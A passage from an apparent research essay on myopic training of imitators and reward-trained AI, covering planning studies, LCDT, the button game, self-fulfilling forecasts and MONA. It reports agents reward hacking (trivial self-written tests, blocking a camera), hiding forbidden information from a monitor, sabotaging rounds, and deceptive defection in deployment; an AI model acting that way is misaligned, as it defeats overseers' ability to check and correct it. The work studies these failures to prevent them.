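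The first objection is that the subagent needs three rather specific beliefs: that it exists in a program on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes its parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the world. Training selects only for help with the current prediction, so a subagent that thought the world ended at the next update would help just as much.

Their second objection is that the subagent could not protect itself. To do well in training, the network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. The subagent only approves that part's answer, and as they put it, "A rock could do that." Training should replace the subagent with a fixed "yes" or put its parameters to better use. Because the subagent can only approve or refuse, it has far too little control to cancel the adjustments training makes to its many parameters.

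They compare this to a network that can identify the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If training continues on pictures alone, the network gets worse at identifying artists. They concede that the objection is not decisive, partly because it depends on the network's design.

The second objection is persuasive against a goal that doesn't help prediction, but less persuasive against the goal Ngo had in mind, which is the demonstrator's own. A model that represents the manager's desire for influence predicts the manager better, so training will preserve that representation. Varied data still give some protection. A model that pursued influence in every role would slant the secretaries' minutes, so it would predict honest minutes badly and incur a higher loss. If every recording came from the manager, there would be no such penalty, and a model that simulated the manager would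 score the same as one that shared the manager's ambition.

### Measuring whether language models prepare for later words

These arguments all assume that imitators plan. Researchers can test this by examining a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations at one word might help with later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next word, and this happens to help with later words too.

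To separate the two, they stop errors at later words from changing the computation at earlier words during training, as in the informal test in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. Training this way does not reward pre-caching.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching clearly helps. The model receives a stream of random numbers and usually just has to repeat the latest one. Occasionally it must instead multiply each of the ten previous numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and add up the sines. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives. When the sum came up only 1% of the time, about 90% of these stored sines were never useful, but the ordinary model still learned to store them. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the model with the cut and 1.26 for always answering zero.

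With real text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design reached an average loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with the cut. A version with no access to earlier words scored 5.33, so the model with the cut kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In the Pythia models, the cut raised loss more as size increased, up to the largest model tested, at 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs, and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones.

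*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studied features in Google's Gemma 2, which are patterns of activation that respond to properties of the text. A simple program can partly predict words up to five places ahead from the model's activations. Features that came from pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that served the next word directly. Therefore, if a program can predict upcoming words from a network's activations, that is weak evidence that the network is preparing for them.

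How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars and on finding paths through networks of points. In the grammar task, the computation before the first output word mostly concerned the next few words. In path-finding, it carried much more information about later steps, even in models trained only on next-token prediction. A path-finder that ignores the destination may take a wrong turn at the start, so predicting even the first step well requires looking ahead. Predicting a planner's actions should require looking ahead for the same reason.

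### Planning a rhyme

Rhymed verse allows a more direct test, because a poet often has to choose a line's last word before the words leading up to it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. When they suppressed these features, the line ended in "habit". When they added the concept "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

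The plan also affected the words leading up to the planned one. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that without the "rabbit" features, the model dropped its comparison and wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". But the evidence came from a few examples in one model, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation. Claude was also trained further after next-token prediction, so its planning may not come from imitation alone.

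Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including versions that had only been pretrained. They measured the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added this difference to the model's activations at a single word while it was writing. Without this change, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

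They then took second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the models to complete the second line. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line had been leading up to it. A similar test used questions with one-word answers. In all 23 models, pushing the model towards an answer that begins with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer. Planning was stronger in larger models and in those trained further to follow instructions.

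Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less evidence of planning. They count a model as planning only if its internal plan for a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that fit it. They gave five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often led a model to write "an" where it had previously failed to.

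Hanna and Ameisen could change the final rhyme of a rhymed couplet about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. This conflicts with the results of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen's method may partly explain the conflict, since they intervened on individual rhyme features and chose them by a rule that misses many of them.

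*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily a model can seem to have a plan that it isn't using. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, although it could also be read at the line break.

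### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Engines of this kind train the network to match the search's move preferences, so the network imitates a planner. They also train it to predict the winner, so any look-ahead it learns may not come from imitation alone.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network with the search switched off. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess when it has to choose each move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not, because simple rules of thumb were least likely to be enough to solve those.

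Each puzzle has a winning sequence of a move, the opponent's reply, and a follow-up move. The researchers disturbed the network's activations one square at a time. Disturbing the square where the follow-up would land cut the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Disturbing the most sensitive unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier could identify the follow-up from the activations with 92% accuracy.

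*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned priors can override this look-ahead when it chooses a move.

The network does more than copy moves, since it computes future moves and uses them to choose the present one. But its chess play cannot show whether it is only simulating a player who is trying to win or has winning as its own goal. Every position in its training has a player who is trying to win, so both would lead to the same moves.

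### Finding goals inside a network

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes three easily confused claims: that a network contains information about possible futures, that it actively works out those futures, and that they influence its choice. Each claim needs its own evidence, and none establishes that the system has goals or desires. Sion's experiment looked for traces of the options a language model had not chosen. In the test that ruled out the simplest alternative explanations, accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model ignored those options, because a different method might have found traces of them.

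The rhyme and chess experiments show that plans can influence a model's choices. They do not test whether an aim persists when the model switches to a different task or imitates a different person, which would distinguish a model with goals of its own from an imitator. We would expect a good simulator of poets to form the "rabbit" plan, and the plan has no further use once the couplet ends.

Researchers have found a persistent goal in a model after deliberately training it to have one. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to appeal to the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features connected with it. An unplanned goal would be harder to find because nobody would know what to look for. Hanna and Ameisen add that such a goal might never be revealed by a single word. They suggest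 starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, and tracing what caused it.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan than pure imitation does. During next-token prediction, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the text and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake. Tests on models trained only on next-token prediction may therefore underestimate how far ahead the finished systems plan.

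## What a short horizon still prevents in an imitator

A pure simulator of the ambitious manager works out the manager's next move and outputs it. If the manager would take over a company by deceiving the board, the simulator will too, as Hubinger conceded. But a model with the goal of imitating well may also have reasons to seek power that the manager never had, and a short horizon can remove those reasons.

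### Why an imitator might want power

An imitator that cares about its accuracy over the coming year would benefit from more computers, because they would let it model the manager in finer detail. It could push the manager into a fixed routine, since routines are easy to predict. It could also try to influence its own training, perhaps by making mistakes that lead the developers to give it easier material.

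These schemes usually reduce accuracy at first. Suppose the imitator matches 90% of the manager's actions, and one deliberately wrong move would simplify the manager's work enough for the imitator to match 99% of the next 20. The wrong move loses 0.9 of a match on average and gains 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. An imitator that counts those 20 actions therefore benefits from the move, while one whose goal concerns only its next action loses 0.9 and gains nothing.

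### Objectives defined over actions

In Hubinger's 2021 proposal, the model's goal is to output whatever HCH would output, regardless of what happens in the world afterwards. Yudkowsky asked why such an agent wouldn't try to get more computing power. Hubinger replied that a goal defined over actions gives it no reason to. Getting new computers would change the world, which isn't part of the goal, and the computers would arrive too late to improve the action that obtained them.

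This works only if the agent has a stable idea of what counts as its action. Hubinger called the line between the agent and the world a Cartesian boundary. He considered it robust if the agent keeps essentially the same idea of its actions and observations no matter what else it learns. Without a robust boundary, a model might discover that its answers exist as electric charges in a data centre and start to count any change to those charges as its own action, even one that a bribed technician makes.

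Hubinger also cited a proof by Turner that the general tendency to seek power disappears when a goal scores the agent's history of actions and observations instead of the state of the world. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, three times. Pressing the left button first disconnects the agent, so its later presses change nothing. If it presses the right button first, its two later presses can lead to four different states of the world. A goal that gives each final state a random score favours starting on the right four times out of five, because four of the five possible states can be reached only by starting on the right. If the goal instead gives each sequence of presses a random score, it favours neither button on average, because four of the eight sequences start with each.

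A short horizon removes a general tendency to seek power, but some goals still require power-seeking, such as "do what the manager would do". Xu and Hubinger point out that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a model is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

### Far-sighted about the company, short-sighted about training

In the comments on Hubinger's proposal, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a reading that distinguishes the manager's concerns from the model's training. The manager plans for shareholders and board votes, so a model that imitates each of the manager's steps inherits foresight about them. But the manager never made plans about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training, so the model has none to copy. Byrnes thought Hubinger was using "deception" in a specific sense closely tied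 to the training process, which would explain why Hubinger could claim to have prevented it. Byrnes was checking his understanding and did not say whether he agreed.

He noted one exception, a demonstrator clever enough to work out that it is in a simulation and try to break out. More ordinary demonstrators could cause the same trouble. If the recordings came from an AI agent that had manipulated its own training, the demonstrator's world would include gradient descent, and the imitator would have plans about it to copy. (Text about AI systems can affect a model's behaviour in a similar way.)

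Another commenter, leogao, explained that ruling out this kind of deception is useful because developers can then tell fairly easily, from a model's behavior in training, whether it has goals they don't want. With a copied planner, this works only some of the time. A copy of an embezzler who steals openly will steal openly in tests, but a copy of one who behaves well whenever the auditors visit will behave well in any test that looks like an audit, even though the copy itself isn't trying to pass.

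### A decision rule that ignores other agents

An agent that cares only about its next action might still hand the work to a new agent with long-term goals, or rewrite itself into one. Hubinger and Adam Shimi designed LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, partly to show that an agent that would do neither is possible.

Under ordinary causal decision theory, an agent looks for the action with the best effects by following the arrows in a causal diagram from its decision to the outcomes it cares about. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* defines a new rule, LCDT, under which the agent does the same after deleting some arrows. On any path from its current decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own, it deletes the last arrow before that other decision. It then uses a fixed expectation about what the other agent will do, based on what it expected itself to do before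 deciding.

A model could flatter an auditor to get a larger budget. The flattery would affect the budget through the auditor's decision. LCDT ignores any effect of the model's action on that decision, so the model calculates no benefit from flattery. This applies only when the model chooses an action, and it can still use an accurate picture of auditors when it learns about the world.

### Working through Iterated Imitation

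Shimi and Hubinger tested LCDT on small decision problems. In the simplest, a human chooses one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent earns 1 for making the same choice. The agent should always choose the more likely action, and LCDT does, because no other agent's decision depends on its own.

Iterated Imitation is harder because honest imitation does not earn the most reward. The agent plays N rounds. In every round but the last, it knows which of two actions the human will take, and it earns 1 for matching. In the last round, a match earns a larger amount, B. The human chooses at random in that round unless the agent was wrong in every earlier round, in which case the human copies the agent.

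An honest imitator matches the first N − 1 rounds and has an even chance in the last, so it can expect

(N − 1) + B/2

An agent that deliberately gets every early round wrong earns nothing until the last round, when it is certain to earn the final prize, B. Over N rounds, this sabotage earns more than honesty on average whenever B is greater than 2(N − 1). With ten rounds and a final prize of 100, an honest agent earns 59 on average, while one that sabotages the early rounds earns 100.

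Causal decision theory recommends making deliberate mistakes in the early rounds, because they can influence the human's last choice. The LCDT agent cuts the links between its early choices and that last choice, so it calculates no benefit from early mistakes and matches the human every time. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would also match the human, because it gives the last round no weight until it gets there. The LCDT agent, by contrast, can value the last round and still not prepare for it. Shimi and Hubinger also considered a variant that follows its influence through one other decision before cutting links, which is enough to make it sabotage the early rounds.

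Another of their problems imitates deceptive alignment. The agent passes through training steps, where an overseer watches, and deployment steps, where nobody does, and it can't tell which kind of step it is in. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the game. Cooperating earns nothing and takes the agent to the next step. With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p can expect

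p + 4p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 5/8, so the best advance plan is to cooperate 3/8 of the time in training for a chance at the larger reward. The LCDT agent assumes that it can't affect the overseer, so it sees nothing to gain or lose in training but something to gain from defecting in deployment. It therefore always defects, and the overseer catches it at the first step. Shimi and Hubinger wanted this result because it exposes the bad incentive while developers can still act on it.

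### If the simulated system is deceptive

An LCDT agent may imitate a system, such as HCH, that is itself deceptive. Shimi and Hubinger still expect some gain in safety in that case. An LCDT agent that imitates one particular system has to model it explicitly, and they think people could understand that model more easily than a network trained simply to act like HCH. If the agent imitates many systems, as a language model does, it has no incentive to manipulate its users into being easier to predict.

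Shimi added in the comments that the simulator may output deceptive actions if the system it simulates would, but has no reason to hide how it arrived at them. Developers could use it to compare simulated systems and look for deception, whereas a deceptive agent posing as a simulator would tamper with their experiments.

Joe Collman, who raised many of the objections to LCDT, doubted that the agent would be easy to understand. The agent only has to run its model of HCH, so it could be little more than a wrapper around an opaque network. Shimi replied that a causal model would at least show which part represents the human. If Shimi is right, someone who inspects a simulator of the manager may find the takeover plan before it goes ahead. The simulator will still contain the plan, though, so someone has to inspect it.

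### What LCDT gives up

An LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes the request will make no difference. If a human decides the agent's reward, the agent has no preference among its actions. Shimi and Hubinger accept this and recommend LCDT mainly for simulating other systems.

Collman argued that the rule also leads to contradictions. Suppose a man is flying a kite and an LCDT agent considers burning it. The agent had given itself a 10% chance of burning the kite, and therefore gave the man a 90% chance of still having a kite to fly. It must keep that 90% figure even when it works out the effects of burning the kite, so it believes both that the kite is gone and that the man can probably still fly it. Collman expected such contradictions everywhere, because nearly every action changes what somebody can do later. An LCDT agent might even delete itself to free disk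 space, assuming that its future self would carry on as before.

Hubinger was willing to accept this. He said LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training. Developers would see the agent delete itself in training and could correct it. An agent whose goal is to imitate HCH wouldn't delete itself anyway, because HCH wouldn't.

Collman then argued that an accurate simulation of HCH seems to need simulated people, who would count as agents. The LCDT agent would ignore its influence on these parts of its own simulation, and would therefore adjust them badly. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped the agent could simulate people without creating agents inside itself, but said there might be no efficient way to do so.

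The rule also depends on the model recognizing agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of cells and signals, none of which is an agent, it makes no cuts, and the rule does not stop it from deceiving that person. One commenter imagined such a model concluding that it could never influence a person, but that certain inputs to "biological neural nets" produced the desired results.

A more serious gap for power-seeking is that LCDT ignores only effects that pass through agents. Shimi and Hubinger note that an LCDT agent could take the first step towards a paperclip factory if it expected its later self to continue the work. It could plan to stockpile steel, even though it couldn't plan to win allies. LCDT therefore has to be combined with a goal that gives the agent no reason to stockpile, such as matching the demonstrator's next action. Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar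 designs, thought LCDT could suppress some but not all deception, and considered it as useful and as imperfect as time limits and heavy discounting.

### The button game

A discount factor of 0 may not be enough on its own to make an agent myopic, so LCDT may still be needed. In the button game in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button raises an agent's reward by 1 and lowers its successor's by 10. Even with a discount factor of 0, the agent may refrain from pressing if it thinks its predecessor chose as it does.

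The two agents do not have to be very similar. Let q be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice. An agent that presses can expect 1 − 10q, and an agent that refrains can expect −10(1 − q). Refraining is better if

20q > 11

so it is enough for the agent to be more than 55% sure that its predecessor chose as it does. An agent that follows causal decision theory would still press, because its predecessor has already acted and nothing it does now can change that. The cooperation comes from treating one's own choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents, which is known as superrationality.

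For an imitator, pressing the button is like giving its best prediction, and refraining is like giving a slightly worse one that makes the next prediction easier. A series of similar imitators could settle into simplifying the manager's work even though none of them cares about the future. Xu and Hubinger apply the game to deception and suggest that the benefit might be avoiding a large parameter update or getting a chance to be deployed.

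Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button still earns 1, but now makes every agent that acts after step 1,000 lose 10. An agent that assigns probability p to being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%. It refrains even though it cares only about the current step, because it doesn't know which step that is. A model that can't tell training from deployment is in a similar position.

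Xu and Hubinger give another example with two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets −1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Selfish players will defect. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions before scoring them. When only one player defects, each player's expected score is now (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, since it yields 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector.

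A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* worried that a hostile agent could simulate 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and reward them for a particular action. The original might then take that action too, because it would be unsure whether it was one of the copies. Cutting links to other agents doesn't help, because a simple non-agent program could hand out the rewards.

Xu and Hubinger proposed looking for a "dumb decision theory". Agents that followed it would always defect against their own copies, never wonder which agent they are or what time it is, and never turn themselves into a cleverer kind of agent. Causal decision theory has some of these properties, but agents that use it would rewrite themselves as cooperative agents, which do better in many of these games.

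### How an outer training loop can restore long-range incentives

Pressing the button always scores 1 more than refraining in the same situation, so training that scores each action separately should teach an agent to press. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether standard training methods teach this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist.

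Their reinforcement learning test resembles the button game. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't see:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so a properly myopic agent should defect.

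In one prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected current loss and removes the first number's variance from the expected loss at the next step, so it reduces loss over time if that variance is above 0.25.

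With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often failed, cooperating with their future selves in the first test and making deliberately bad predictions in the second.

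The outer loop doesn't have to look further ahead to cause this failure, since learners also failed when it compared them after every step, using only the reward from that step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop picks up a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward. If one learner in a cooperating group starts to defect, it earns 1/2 and the outer loop copies it. On the next step, its earlier defection reduces its reward to −1/2, the lowest in the group.

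Two further experiments separated these explanations. In one, the outer loop used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, to maximize the total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon can be enough to produce it. The other experiment used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, many of the defections it learns from followed earlier ones, which makes defecting look worse than it is. These failures continued when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. However, they depended on starting the agent with one artificial memory of defecting twice and a cooperative first state. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect.

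The policy in the reinforcement learning test was a single number that set the probability of defecting. It couldn't plan, so all the far-sightedness in its behaviour came from the selection process. Checking whether a model reasons about the future would therefore miss non-myopic behaviour that arises this way.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so its cooperation benefits whichever learner comes next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very short intervals. Ten learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

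Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small network learned to predict clicks. Adding population-based training to a group of 20 networks made their predictions improve faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users sooner. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at low accuracy, and caused more only in networks with an accuracy above 60%. Context swapping didn't help here.

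An imitator that learns from a fixed set of recordings is safe from this effect, whatever the outer loop, because its predictions can't change the recordings. The risk appears when its outputs influence the people it imitates and developers then train it on those people's later behavior. A company that deploys several versions of a model and keeps the one that predicts its users best over six months is running a slow outer loop. Krueger and colleagues didn't test selection this weak.

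### Predictions that make themselves true

Sometimes a prediction affects the outcome it is scored against. A discount factor of 0 doesn't remove the incentive to influence that outcome, because the benefit counts toward the same prediction's score.

Suppose a well-known forecaster announces the chance that a bank will fail this week. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. Three announcements would turn out to be exactly right:

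| Announced chance of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Average logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.098 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

A forecaster that chooses its announcement to minimize its loss will announce a 99% chance that the bank fails, and so cause the failure, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than an unlikely one. It will do this even if its objective gives no weight to later outcomes or to harming the bank.

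Krueger and colleagues mention a similar case, in which someone drives up the price of an asset they own by publicly predicting that it will rise. Predictions can also prevent what they predict, and that is often the aim. A good collision warning makes the driver brake, so the collision doesn't happen.

An imitator can make its predictions come true by influencing its demonstrator. For example, a model might draft a manager's emails and then train on what the manager sends. If the manager is busy and accepts most drafts, each draft partly determines the target it is scored against. Training may then favour drafts that the manager will accept without thinking, rather than emails the manager would have written alone. The drafts could drift far from the manager's own habits while measured accuracy rises.

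Developers can prevent this by scoring the model against something its output can't affect. They could withhold a random share of the drafts and train only on the emails the manager wrote without seeing a draft. Holtman compared LCDT with these designs, known as counterfactual oracles. They break the first link in the chain from the system's output to a human decision, while LCDT breaks the last.

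Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*, published in April 2026, describes a scheme that deliberately uses a model's later outputs as targets for its earlier ones, to get useful long-range forecasts from a model that optimizes only for scores it will receive soon. Developers ask the model what it will predict at the next time step, reward it according to the prediction it then makes, and use the real outcome only at the final step. For example, a January forecast about December could be scored against the February forecast. The scheme seems to need the kind of myopia that the button game puts in doubt. If the monthly forecasters cooperated like superrational agents, they could all give the same convenient number, and only the last would be penalized for being wrong.

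## What short-horizon reward training removes and what it leaves

A language model that has imitated power-seekers may already act like them when reward training begins. Whether myopic reward training removes this tendency depends on how much immediate reward the copied actions receive.

### Reward training starts from an imitator

Reward training often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the standard objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For a single choice it is

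Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log (π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability of action a under the starting policy, π(a) is its probability after reward training, r(a) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as is an imitator's excess loss.

The best policy under this objective is

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of π* turns it into β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero and π equals π*.

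With only two actions, Z cancels out, and reward training multiplies the odds of the first action against the second by exp(d/β), where d is the first action's reward minus the second's.

In the three-step example, a model that imitated a mixed group of demonstrators took control 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Working pays 1 more at the first step. If β is 1, myopic reward training divides the odds by e, about 2.7, and the rate of taking control falls to 8.4%. If β is 0.1, it divides them by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the rate falls to about 0.001%. Smaller differences in pay have smaller effects:

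| Extra immediate reward for working | Rate of taking control, β = 1 | Rate of taking control, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 8.4% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −0.1 | 21.6% | 40.5% |

Myopic training helps because it leaves out the later benefits of taking control. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking control is worth 2.42 more than working, and reward training at β = 1 would raise the rate from 20% to 74%. Myopic training avoids this increase, but it also leaves out the later harm. When both actions give the same immediate reward, the rate stays at 20% at any penalty strength β, because equal rewards favour neither action.

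Ties like this seem likely in practice. For example, an agent might give itself an administrator account while repairing a company's server. If the grader checks only whether the server works, the agent gets full marks with or without the account. Other copied habits may never affect the score, because no task in the reward stage offers a chance to take control.

### How MONA separates foresight from reward

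Approval reward can break such ties, since an overseer can give the administrator account a lower score even though the server works. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines approval reward with a short planning horizon.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do what the sensor would have caught. MONA does not address single-step tricks, such as flattering a user in one reply.

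MONA replaces the later rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning with a judgment about them, so the agent maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for the task and r_A is the approval. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much action a, taken in situation s, improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but the approval must not depend on what the action actually led to. An agent can therefore learn to carry out a long plan, provided the overseer can see why each step is useful.

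Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting incentives. An agent has a control incentive on some part of the world if it could earn more by setting that part directly. One can find these incentives by drawing an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, then looking for paths from the agent's action, through the part in question, to a reward that counts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all later rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive on every later situation and reward. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the current reward, the current approval and the situation the action immediately produces.

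An agent trained with MONA therefore gains no reward from disabling a camera that will matter ten steps later. It can still gain reward by making the overseer overrate its current action. The theorem is about what training rewards, so it does not show that a model that already disables cameras will stop.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers told to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. The model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote the solution and earned a reward for the share of the tests that the solution passed, minus a small penalty for length. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, but only ordinary training also counted the solution's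 score towards the reward for the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its own tests trivial. When it had to write a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

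In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide on them. The decisions were not supposed to depend on a certain personal characteristic, although using it would have earned more reward. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in the tone of its summaries and use it in its decisions. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and it achieved roughly the best score possible without that information. Changing only the personal characteristic in the applications greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but left the MONA model's score almost the same.

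In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going into the hole, so the agent was meant to score only once. But it could score twice if it first blocked the camera's view with a box. The researchers based approval on the score that an agent doing the task as intended would get from each position. MONA agents pushed one box into the hole, while ordinary agents learned to block the camera.

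*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from the MONA team's released data on neural-network agents. After ordinary training, the agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, they did the task as intended in 99.9% and never hacked the reward.

A fourth environment showed no difference between MONA and ordinary training. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The ordinarily trained agents tried several ways of coordinating, including signals hidden in their bids, but then returned to bidding up to their limits, as MONA agents did. Training with a longer horizon rewards such a strategy but may still fail to find it.

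### Longer horizons and weaker approval

The grid was small enough for the researchers to compute the best behaviour for any planning horizon up to the full 50 steps. With accurate approval, agents that looked one step ahead did the intended task, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew.

When the researchers added random noise to the approval, one-step agents often failed at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon helped. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any hacking. Agents that received no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task. In another version, where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it started to hack. Developers could use this margin if they knew how many steps the shortest hack takes, but they usually will not know.

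A shorter horizon is not always safer. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can complete a much longer hack if the preparations happen to earn reward within those few steps. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents unlikely and much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. But an imitator does not need such luck, because its demonstrator may already have found the preparations and shown how to make them.

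Real overseers will also lack the exact approval scores used in the grid experiment. Heath replaced them with the predictions of two simple models. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the approval score was the first minus the second. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

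### Which habits survive

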